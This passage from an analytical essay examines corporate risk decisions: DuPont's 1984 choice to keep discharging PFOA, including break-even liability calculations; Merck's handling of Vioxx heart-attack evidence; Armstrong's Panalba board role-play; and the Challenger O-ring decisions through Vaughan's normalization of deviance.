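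In May of that year the heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or change nothing. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop using it. They chose to change nothing, and production later more than doubled.

Stopping the use of PFOA would have put annual profits of $100 million to $200 million at risk. Shapira and Zingales value those profits at about $1.1 billion in 1984 money. The incinerator was far cheaper, at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Using a discount rate of 5.6% after inflation, they put its full cost at $18.8 million in 1984 money, which is roughly the cost of running it forever. If DuPont had shut it down in 2013, when it gave up PFOA, the cost would be about $15 million.

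The incinerator was clearly worth its cost to society. Shapira and Zingales estimate the harm from PFOA at $369 million, almost 20 times the incinerator's cost. Their estimate covers only the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and excludes all environmental damage.

### The break-even probability

DuPont's owners, however, would pay only for whatever harm the courts and regulators charged to the company. Shapira and Zingales assume that the managers foresaw the eventual bill exactly. They discount each payment to 1984 at 9.8%, the interest rate on short-term US government debt at the time. This table repeats the sum at their rate:

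| Year | Payment | Amount, $ million | Value in 1984, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2005 | Class action over drinking water | 107 | 15.0 |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | 350 | 49.1 |
| 2005 | Federal settlement for withholding information | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| 2017 | About 3,500 personal lawsuits | 670 | 30.6 |
| | Total | about 1,144 | about 97 |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. If π is the probability that DuPont is caught and has to pay, going on without the incinerator is cheaper when

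$18.8 million > π × $100 million

which is true whenever π is below about 19%. Stopping altogether would not have paid the owners even if punishment had been certain, because they would have given up $1.1 billion in profits to avoid a loss of $100 million.

Shapira and Zingales also describe the result as a $1 billion penalty in 2017 that was worth $100 million in 1984. That is too high for a penalty paid entirely in 2017, which would have been worth about $46 million in 1984 when discounted at 9.8% a year. Their $100 million is right only because DuPont paid a large part of the bill in 2005.

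DuPont's bill was small in 1984 terms mainly because it came so late. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if every payment had come ten years sooner, the bill would have been worth $255 million in 1984 and the break-even probability would have fallen to 7.4%. For payments 20 years sooner, they give a bill of $746 million and a probability of 2.5%, although their own discount rate produces about $650 million and 2.9%. In 2023 DuPont and two companies that grew out of it, Chemours and Corteva, agreed to pay US water systems another $1.185 billion over PFOA and related chemicals. Discounted to 1984, that adds only $31 million to the actual bill and lowers the break-even probability from 19% to about 15%.

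The answer depends on interest rates, which were very high in 1984. At 5%, the payments in the table would have been worth about $300 million, and the break-even probability would have been about 6% if the incinerator's cost were unchanged. Including damage to DuPont's reputation, which Shapira and Zingales left out, would lower the threshold further. But they also assume that the incinerator would have removed the whole liability. DuPont had been releasing PFOA since 1951, and nothing it built in 1984 could have removed what was already in the water. If the incinerator had prevented only half of the later claims, polluting would have paid at any probability below 38%.

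### The odds of being caught

Shapira and Zingales argue that the real probability was well under 19%, because DuPont's punishment depended on four pieces of bad luck. A farmer whose cattle were dying happened to have a family connection to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails before they realized that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical check-ups before they fell ill. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to take a blood test and answer questions, which produced a health study of about 65,000 people. If four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only 6.25% of the time.

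This argument is weaker than the rest of the study. Any particular route to discovery looks unlikely in hindsight, but DuPont could have been caught in other ways. A 3M employee had raised concerns with the regulator, and 3M then announced that it would stop making PFOA. The four events were not fully independent either, since the same unusual lawyer was behind the blood tests. Some of them also increased how much DuPont had to pay more than the chance that it would have to pay at all. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency offered companies reduced penalties for late reports of chemical risks. Companies sent in 11,000, four times as many as in the previous 15 years, so most of those that had withheld reports before then had evidently not been caught.

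### Whether DuPont's managers did the sum

DuPont's managers may never have done this calculation. They knew the price of the incinerator, but Shapira and Zingales found no estimate from 1984 of the chance of getting caught. As with Ford's 1971 review, the managers had a figure for the saving but apparently none for the danger.

It is also not certain that DuPont's managers expected a huge bill. Shapira and Zingales rely on an internal description of PFOA as DuPont's "number one legal issue", but they date it to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. The memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low, long-term exposure was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales mention this in a footnote and note that the memo omitted key facts. The managers may have believed the consensus, or it may have been cover for a decision they already wanted to make. Their sincerity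 is harder to believe because DuPont set strict exposure limits for its own staff, while the memo gave no limit for the neighbours.

The later evidence is more damning. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down about PFOA. In 1994 recipients of a memo on its effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding. This is close to the wilful blindness that courts recognize, and it suggests that people at DuPont thought about liability and acted to postpone it. The documents don't show DuPont's directors or chief executives taking an active part in this, and 19 of the 29 directors of 1984 had died or retired by the time the press took an interest.

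DuPont was not risking its survival. Its annual sales exceeded $30 billion in 1984, so L was far below W, as it was for Ford.

### Whether penalties deter companies

If managers reason as the formula assumes, tougher penalties should reduce offending. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, gathered 265 eligible studies to test this. They grouped the usable results by type of legal measure, study design, and whether a study looked at people, companies or regions, which gave them 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and none was strong.

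Punitive sanctions, such as fines and prosecutions, had no consistent effect on individuals or companies. Results for regulatory measures, such as inspections, were contradictory. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a clear benefit, while 18 that measured correlations found slightly more offending where regulation was tighter, though that difference could be due to chance. Combinations of measures had small but significant deterrent effects on both individuals and companies. Older and less rigorous studies tended to find stronger deterrence, so even these modest results may be too favourable.

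*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, analysed 80 effects from 58 studies. According to its abstract, regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and not in every type of study, whereas combined measures worked consistently. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. It did not recalculate the effect of penalties, but it found that many companies offend occasionally and some chronically, and noted that companies rarely face criminal sanctions.

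Weak deterrence could mean either that managers do not calculate, as Vaughan argued, or that they calculate perfectly and ignore penalties that are small, unlikely or 30 years away. These averages also provide little evidence about products that kill slowly, because only one of the 159 effects that Simpson and colleagues coded concerned consumer safety. About half concerned environmental offences, and most of the rest concerned financial ones.

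### What victims have to prove

Long delays also make it harder to prove who caused an illness. In an ordinary American injury case, the victim must show that the defendant's product more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a chemical multiplies the risk of a disease by R. Among exposed people who get the disease, the share who would not otherwise have had it is roughly

(R − 1) / R

If exposure doubles the risk of a disease, it accounts for 50% of cases among exposed people, just short of "more likely than not". In the figures Shapira and Zingales cite from the independent science panel that studied PFOA, exposure doubled the risk of kidney cancer, so the share is exactly 50%. The risk of testicular cancer at least tripled, which gives 67% or more. High cholesterol rose from 1,500 to 2,100 people in every 10,000, which gives only 29%. A company could therefore cause hundreds or thousands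 of cases of a common condition and owe nothing for any of them if courts applied this arithmetic strictly. Courts are often more flexible, and DuPont settled its cases together.

This helps explain why asbestos ruined its largest maker. Asbestosis is by definition caused by asbestos, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, has few other common causes. Once patients with these diseases could sue, the company could hardly blame anything else. The statistical evidence against cigarette makers was nearly as strong, since heavy smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer more than tenfold, but they could tell juries that smokers had chosen to smoke.

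Raising penalties would not fix this, and Shapira and Zingales warn that it could make companies hide more. One of their proposals is to charge interest from the date of the harm. If courts compounded that interest at the rate the company uses to discount the future, delay would save the company nothing. Most courts that award interest use simple interest instead. At 9.8%, a $100 debt from 1984 paid in 2017 would grow to about $423 with simple interest and about $2,187 with compound interest. Even compound interest would not have helped the victims of Johns-Manville, who were already owed more than the company was worth.

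## Merck and Vioxx: reading ambiguous evidence about a best-selling drug

Heart attacks are so common that a drug can cause thousands of them without any doctor noticing. Detecting them requires comparing large groups of patients, and the results may still be ambiguous. The American drug company Merck faced such results in March 2000, ten months after it began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis. Tobacco executives had little room for honest doubt about the harm of smoking by the 1960s, but Merck had an innocent explanation for its results that some outside experts took seriously.

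Older anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and can cause dangerous stomach bleeding. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks mainly COX-2, so it is easier on the stomach. But COX-1 also helps blood to clot. Aspirin lowers the risk of a heart attack by blocking COX-1, and Vioxx does not have that effect.

People at Merck had worried about clots for years before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes a 1997 email in which Briggs Morrison, a Merck executive, warned that barring aspirin from a trial would produce more clots "and kill the drug". Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist, suggested excluding patients with heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

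### Twenty heart attacks against four

Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx was safer for the stomach than naproxen. The 8,076 patients, who all had rheumatoid arthritis, took one of the two drugs for about nine months. The Vioxx dose was twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

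The New England Journal of Medicine published the trial in November 2000 with only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. In *Expression of Concern* (2005), its editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen complained that at least two of the authors knew about the other three four and a half months before publication. The omission barely changed the overall comparison, but it helped the authors suggest that the problem lay with patients who should have been taking aspirin anyway. Among the other patients, including the three missing cases raised the count on Vioxx from 9 to 12, against 4 on naproxen.

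No patients in VIGOR took a placebo, so the trial alone could not show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. When Merck announced the results on 27 March 2000, it credited naproxen.

### The naproxen explanation

The idea was plausible because naproxen also makes blood less likely to clot. Merck's earlier trials, some of which used a placebo, had shown no clear excess of heart attacks on Vioxx, although most were small or short. When the FDA's advisers met in February 2001, the cardiologist Steven Nissen thought the figures suggested "at least in part" that naproxen protected the heart. Berman objects that Nissen and several other advisers had undisclosed interests in the companies concerned. But six months later Nissen and two colleagues published a review that still allowed for both explanations, urged caution in prescribing such drugs, and called for a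 trial designed to measure the risk to the heart.

To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents about 30%. If naproxen worked as well as aspirin, the patients who took it would have had about 6 heart attacks without it instead of 4, and the Vioxx group's 20 would still be more than three times as many. Luck might have exaggerated the gap, since there were so few cases, and the editors' analysis allowed for a true ratio between the two groups' heart attack rates as low as about 1.7. But a drug as protective as aspirin would produce a ratio of only about 1.4.

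Bruce Psaty, a professor of medicine, made a similar argument at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in November 2004. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, told the senators that tens of millions of people had taken naproxen over perhaps 20 years and that nobody had reported such an effect before.

Jüni, Nartey and colleagues later combined the randomized trials in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004). They found that by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had already had about 2.3 times as many heart attacks as the comparison groups, and it made little difference whether those groups took naproxen, another drug or a placebo. That result rested on only 52 heart attacks, more than 20 of them from VIGOR. Studies of ordinary patients suggested that naproxen lowers the risk by about 14%, so Merck's explanation was probably partly right, but the effect was far too small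 to account for the difference in heart attacks.

Merck's own scientists could see that Vioxx might harm the heart. On 9 March 2000 Edward Scolnick, the head of its research laboratories, wrote that the heart problems "are clearly there" and came from the drug's mechanism, "as we worried it was". Four days later Reicin sent him the only study she could find of whether an anti-inflammatory drug protects the heart, which did not test naproxen. In January 2001 Scolnick told the chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, that it was impossible to prove that naproxen explained all of the difference. That August, Morrison called the company's analysis "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data".

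Berman concludes from these emails that Merck knew Vioxx was dangerous. Scolnick's first message is the best evidence for that, but he may have meant either that Vioxx caused clots or only that it lacked aspirin's protection. His plan to patent a version of Vioxx with an added anti-clotting drug would have made sense in either case. The emails do show that senior scientists knew the naproxen explanation was unproven while the company was publicly relying on it.

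### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also hoped that Vioxx might prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease, and it tested the drug against a placebo in elderly patients. If more people died on Vioxx in these trials, naproxen could not be the reason. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from lawsuits to compare a Merck statistician's internal count of deaths with the one Merck sent to the FDA three months later:

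| Patients | Group | Internal count, April 2001 | Count sent to the FDA, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Alzheimer's disease | Vioxx | 13 | 14 |
| | Placebo | 3 | 8 |
| With mild memory problems | Vioxx | 21 | 15 |
| | Placebo | 9 | 9 |
| Both trials | Vioxx | 34 | 29 |
| | Placebo | 12 | 17 |

The groups were almost equal in size. The statistician calculated that patients on Vioxx had died at three times the rate of those on placebo.

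The two counts differ because Merck changed which deaths it included. For the first trial, the July figures covered three more months, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. For the second trial, Merck apparently left out people who died more than 14 days after they stopped taking the pills, which removed six deaths on Vioxx. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to count only patients still taking a drug. But Merck used a longer period for one trial and a shorter one for the other, and both choices narrowed the gap between deaths on Vioxx and deaths on placebo.

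In December 2001 the FDA asked whether the boards overseeing the patients' safety knew about the extra deaths. Merck replied that it had not told the ethics boards, that the second trial had no separate safety board, and that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Yet in slides prepared for a meeting a month earlier, Merck staff had combined three Alzheimer's trials and estimated that the risk of death on Vioxx was about two and a half times the risk on placebo. If Vioxx had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 trials. The second trial continued until 2003, and a further 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died.

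In Merck's favour, the excess was in deaths from all causes, and when the FDA revised the drug's label in 2002, the available data from these trials showed no increase in heart attacks and strokes. But in the completed data, 21 patients on Vioxx had died of heart disease, compared with 6 on placebo. Kronmal, who did that analysis, had been a paid expert for people suing Merck. A lawyer for Merck said the company had already rebutted the allegations in court and had later given the FDA the revised figures, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*.

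Merck's reply to the FDA is harder to explain as an honest mistake than any other evidence against the company. Someone at Merck had done the right calculation, but the company gave the FDA a more reassuring answer.

### What Merck told doctors

More than 3,000 Merck sales representatives promoted Vioxx to American doctors. In *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*, a memo to his fellow Democrats on a congressional committee, Henry Waxman (2005) described the representatives' instructions. When doctors began asking about heart attacks in the spring of 2000, Merck gave the representatives a "Cardiovascular Card". According to the card, patients on older anti-inflammatory drugs died of heart attacks and strokes at eight times the rate of patients on Vioxx.

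Merck left VIGOR out of the card and relied on trials from before the drug's approval. Fewer than 300 people in those trials took the VIGOR dose for more than six months, compared with about 4,000 in VIGOR. The card gave a death rate of 0.1 for Vioxx and zero for placebo, so there were evidently very few deaths. An FDA reviewer told congressional staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors such a comparison.

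In February 2001 the FDA's advisers voted that doctors should be told about the heart attacks in VIGOR. The next day Merck ordered its representatives not to bring up the trial, and to tell any doctor who did, "I cannot discuss the study with you." Merck then spent about six months resisting the warning the FDA wanted on the label. The label they agreed on in April 2002 listed the risk under the milder heading of "precautions" and called the significance of the findings "unknown". Merck taught its representatives to point worried doctors to that word.

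Waxman had no documents from Merck's competitors, so he could not say whether Merck behaved worse than they did. Hiding an awkward result also doesn't prove that the people who hid it believed it. But if Merck trusted its explanation for the result, it could have given doctors both.

### The trial that ended the drug

In 2000, Merck considered running a trial to settle the question but decided against it. According to company papers from the time, quoted by Berman, such a trial would send the "wrong signal" about Merck's confidence in Vioxx, and there was no "compelling marketing need" for it. This is close to wilful blindness, although the managers may have feared the publicity from a trial more than its result.

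Merck got the answer anyway, from APPROVe, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, which would have given the company another use to market. About 2,600 people took either an ordinary dose of Vioxx or a placebo. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reported that by September 2004, 3.5% of those on Vioxx had had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo. Topol, a cardiologist and one of Nissen's co-authors, called the discovery "happenstance". Merck stopped the trial and withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September.

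Even so, the trial counts in Merck's favour. Managers who were sure that Vioxx caused heart attacks would have had a strong reason to end a long placebo-controlled trial that could prove it. They let it run, and when the result came they withdrew the drug at once instead of trying to keep selling it with a stronger warning on the label.

Merck's board paid for an investigation by John Martin, a former judge who was then a lawyer at Debevoise & Plimpton. His report took 20 months, ran to 1,700 pages and cost $21 million, according to Claims Journal (2006). Martin criticized some employees but concluded that "management acted with integrity" given what it knew at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* reports that William Bowen, the director who led the board's inquiry, said there was no evidence that senior people had knowingly put patients at risk in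 ways they should not have. Jay Gould, a lawyer not involved in the case, said that a firm in Martin's position was not paid to be impartial.

Martin's most interesting evidence was that several senior people, including Scolnick and Gilmartin, said they or their relatives had taken Vioxx until the day Merck withdrew it. If true, this suggests they did not think it very dangerous. But the APPROVe figures imply about one extra heart attack or stroke for every 60 patients over a trial planned to last three years, and someone in constant pain might knowingly accept that risk.

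Merck's leaders most likely came to believe an explanation that suited them, and then avoided or played down evidence that could have changed their minds. This is the most blameworthy version of the cognitive explanation. It fits the sales campaign and the reply to the FDA less well, because in both cases Merck withheld information from people who might have interpreted it differently.

### What Vioxx cost Merck

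Merck at first refused to settle. By September 2006 it faced more than 14,200 lawsuits and had won four of the eight that had reached a verdict. The number of claimants rose to nearly 30,000, according to Harlan Krumholz and colleagues. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the injury claims. It paid another $950 million in 2011 to end federal and state cases, and pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. In 2016 it agreed to pay shareholders $830 million.

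These payments total about $6.6 billion, slightly more than two and a half years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate of $2.5 billion a year. Merck's total sales in 2003 were about $22.5 billion and its profit was about $6.8 billion, so the settlements cost it roughly one year's profit, not counting lawyers' fees. Merck's shares fell by about 27% on the day of the withdrawal, a loss of about $27 billion. Part of that was the value of future Vioxx sales, which Merck would have lost whenever the drug's risks became known. The company was still worth more than $70 billion, and its survival was never seriously in doubt.

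An amoral calculator might have chosen to keep selling Vioxx in 2000 rather than withdraw it. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, the three settlements were worth about $3.5 billion in 2000, and four and a half more years of sales at $2.5 billion a year were worth about $9.5 billion. Staying on the market therefore paid if Merck kept more than about 37 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, which is plausible for a pill that costs little to make. But Merck could also have warned doctors properly and kept selling to patients with bad stomachs and healthy hearts. It would have lost some sales, but fewer people would have had a reason to sue.

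The law on causation helped Merck too. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, the APPROVe figures imply that Vioxx accounted for about 46% of the heart attacks and strokes among people who took it, just short of the 50% that "more likely than not" requires. The Texas Supreme Court overturned a $32 million jury award against Merck because it found no reliable evidence that Vioxx could have caused the patient's death.

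### The Panalba experiment

Merck's managers could tell themselves that the danger was unproven. *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (Armstrong, 1977) describes a role-playing exercise on what people do when they have no such excuse. The exercise was based on Panalba, an antibiotic that the drug company Upjohn fought to keep on the American market in 1969.

Seven players formed Upjohn's board and had 45 minutes to reach a decision. They learned that Panalba caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, that competitors sold equally good and safer drugs at about the same price, and that the FDA planned to ban it. It brought in 12% of the company's American income. The board could recall the drug at once, take one of three middle courses, such as selling it until the ban, or keep selling it while using lawyers and politicians to block the ban. Armstrong ran several versions:

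| Type of board | Groups | Recalled the drug | Took a middle course | Fought the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about whom to serve | 57 | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Told to serve shareholders | 41 | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Told to consider everyone affected | 57 | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| Included representatives of those affected | 59 | 29% | 49% | 22% |

When Armstrong described the case to 71 other people in a questionnaire, 97% called fighting the ban irresponsible and 2% said they would have done it. Nearly 2,000 players took part across 10 countries, and neither age nor nationality made a significant difference.

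Boards of the last two types also received estimates of what each option would cost customers, employees and shareholders. Armstrong invented these figures, in which fighting the ban saved shareholders $16 million compared with a recall and cost customers $33.8 million. Neither the estimates nor the instruction made boards more responsible alone, but the two together did.

Some players dealt with their discomfort by misreading the information so that the drug seemed less harmful. Merck's scientists could have done the same far more easily, because their evidence really was ambiguous.

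Armstrong argued that role-playing predicts behaviour better than asking people what they would do. He reported that it had produced results broadly similar to those of ordinary experiments in 11 of 13 earlier comparisons, and 79% of his boards given no instruction made the same choice as Upjohn. But Upjohn is a single company, and his players, most of them students, knew that no patient would die and that nobody would sue them or end their careers. He had also told them that bad publicity would hardly affect Upjohn's other profits and had not mentioned lawsuits, so the exercise tested whether people would harm outsiders for money, not whether they would risk their own firm.

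The mixed boards differed from the ordinary ones in their members as well as their duties. Armstrong had replaced four insiders, all of whom owned shares or had launched Panalba, with four people who held no shares. The mixed boards' results may be due as much to removing people with a personal stake as to adding a consumer representative.

Armstrong ran about 40% of the groups himself, and 32 other people ran the rest between 1972 and 1977. The ordinary boards made much the same choices whether or not Armstrong was in charge. Later versions of the case have used questionnaires that people answer alone, without the pressure of a board meeting. No independent team appears to have repeated the full exercise on a similar scale.

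## The Challenger launch: how a known fault came to seem acceptable

Merck kept its doubts about Vioxx from doctors and regulators, but engineers and managers at NASA and one of its contractors discussed a fault in the space shuttle's booster rockets for years, wrote reports on it, and approved launch after launch. On 28 January 1986, the fault destroyed the shuttle *Challenger* 73 seconds after liftoff and killed all seven people on board, including a schoolteacher. Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance to explain why the launches had gone ahead.

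### The joint and its two seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle during its first two minutes of flight. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), the pressure at ignition had to push the first ring into a narrow gap before hot gas could escape. The second ring was a backup, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat.

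Thiokol's designers expected the pressure to close the gap, but in a 1977 test the gap widened, which could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. In December 1982 the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, accepted that the backup might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required the shuttle to survive any such failure, so a headquarters official signed a waiver and flights continued.

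Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. It did so on the second flight, and over the next few years the damage got worse:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why they judged it safe to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | They blamed holes in the putty, and later changed the putty |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded two first rings | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory |
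| January 1985 | Gas had got past first rings in both boosters, and heat had reached a backup ring | They counted on the backup ring, and called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had lost 0.032 | They blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure, and raised the pressure |

The leak test contributed to the damage. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed, and the air could blow holes in the putty. As NASA raised the test pressure on one type of joint, the share of flights with damage to those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect but wanted to be sure that the rings sealed.

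The January 1985 flight was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F. Thiokol then tested how the rubber behaved in the cold. At 100°F, a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, the ring had less than a second to seal the gap. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Less than three weeks later, a briefing at NASA headquarters identified the weak backup as the most critical problem but still concluded it was safe to keep flying.

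### The call on the eve of the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers asked for a telephone conference, which began at 8:45 that evening and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The engineers argued that cold O-rings would be stiffer and slower to seal, and they recommended not launching below 53°F.

Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, testified to the commission that he had objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joints and Thiokol was inventing one the night before a launch. He had asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. George Hardy, another Marshall official, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against its advice.

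Boisjoly could not quantify his fears. When someone pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, he replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he had no further data.

The flight records supported him better than that comparison did. According to the commission's table of earlier flights, joints of the kind that failed on *Challenger* had shown damage or signs of heat on all four flights with joints below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. If temperature made no difference, all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven affected only about once in 250 times. The higher leak-test pressure explains part of the gap, because NASA introduced it before any of the cold flights. But among the 15 flights after that change, damage or signs of heat still appeared on all four cold flights and only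 two of the 11 warm ones.

Thiokol's staff then muted the line and talked among themselves for half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then approved the launch. Lund later explained that they normally had to show that the rocket was ready, but had slipped into looking for proof that it would fail, and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

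Late that night Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the argument over the rings, because he considered it settled at his level. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections. When *Challenger* lifted off, its joints were at about 31°F.

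### The case for a calculated gamble

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches after the April 1985 damage was found, then waived it six times in a row before *Challenger*, and the officials above him knew nothing about it. Budget cuts had also pushed NASA to fly more often. All this gives reason to suspect that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the Marshall centre, summarises the commission's view as being that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, though those who only should have known may have been negligent rather than knowingly reckless.

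Any manager who believed the engineers' warning had a selfish reason to delay the launch. In an earlier call that day, Thiokol's staff had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. After the accident, NASA took 975 days to fly a shuttle again. Counting only lost flying time, a one-day delay was worthwhile if the cold added more than about a 0.1% chance of disaster, and waiting until April was worthwhile if it added more than about 6%. No one knew beforehand how long the shuttles would be grounded, but everyone knew that losing a crew would set NASA back far more than a day. The managers therefore probably thought the extra danger was tiny, unless they feared that the 53°F limit would keep disrupting the schedule.

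### Vaughan's alternative

Vaughan had been looking for a case of misconduct by an organization that did not seek profit, and she expected *Challenger* to be one. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she described how the evidence changed her mind. She checked the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three complied with the rules. A waiver was a signed document allowing an exception after an extra review, but the commissioners had taken "waive" to mean "ignore". The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked them on the booster charts, also appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA had defined the procedure behind the phrase before the first flight, because engineers knew they could not remove every danger from an experimental craft.

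She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards and found a repeating cycle. Engineers saw unexpected damage and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, found a cause or a safety margin, and officially declared the risk acceptable. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and the accepted damage became the standard for judging the next case. In 1981 any erosion surprised the engineers, but by 1985 they were comparing new erosion with the maximum they had predicted. In this process, called normalization of deviance, the people involved saw each step as a small extension of a decision they had already justified, and nobody had to decide to ignore a danger.

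In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure shaped ordinary judgement because engineers and managers had similar training and expected to trade safety against cost and time. One booster manager told her he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the O-rings, because a sunken booster cost more than an eroded ring. Engineers and managers had both approved the earlier flights, and the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had produced the risk assessments behind those approvals.

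Vaughan argued that nobody stepped in because of structural secrecy, meaning that many people knew about the erosion but few saw the pattern. At first, damage would appear, engineers would fix something, and several clean flights would follow. Later, the damage became so common that it no longer stood out. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued all day over thick packets of charts. By the top level, the review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, with the doubts removed. NASA's safety staff depended on the engineers to tell them what was serious, and the commission found that nobody had thought to invite the safety staff to the call on the night before the launch.

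Some of Vaughan's corrections go too far. She pointed out that when Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, used the word "unacceptable" in 1977, he was describing the option of making "no change" to the joint, not the joint itself. But the commission quoted that phrase accurately, and a 1979 memo that Ray wrote for his boss called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". She also argued that "catastrophe" was a routine category at NASA, so Boisjoly's memo sounded less alarming to insiders than it does now. That is hard to accept, because the memo also describes his "honest and very real fear". Marshall also apparently broke a NASA rule that required managers to report launch constraints to the programme office.

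The response to the April 1985 damage is also harder to explain as ordinary caution. The erosion was almost twice the predicted maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the prediction had failed for one kind of joint, he should have doubted it for the other. He answered that the damaged ring had been faulty from the start and that the stronger leak test would catch such faults in future. Vaughan's account would lead us to expect him to have a reason, but this one was convenient and he had little evidence for it.

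### Two estimates of the same risk

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24, although the count included early models.

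The shuttles made 135 flights before NASA retired them in 2011, and two ended in disaster. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about one in a million. With a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about 39%.

Feynman was especially scornful of the claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three". The claim was based on a test in which a ring failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion seen in January 1985. He compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The designers had not meant the beam to crack, so the crack shows that the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The earlier safe flights were also weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there was about a 38% chance that all 24 flights before the *Challenger*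 disaster would be completed safely.

In a passage from his conclusion quoted by the blog Laboratorium (2003), Feynman allowed that the managers may have "sincerely believed" their figure, which would mean that they and the engineers were hardly communicating. The figure had little basis in any case. According to the philosopher Robert Allinson's *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), NASA's assessors chose a word such as "remote" and then converted it into 1 in 100,000.

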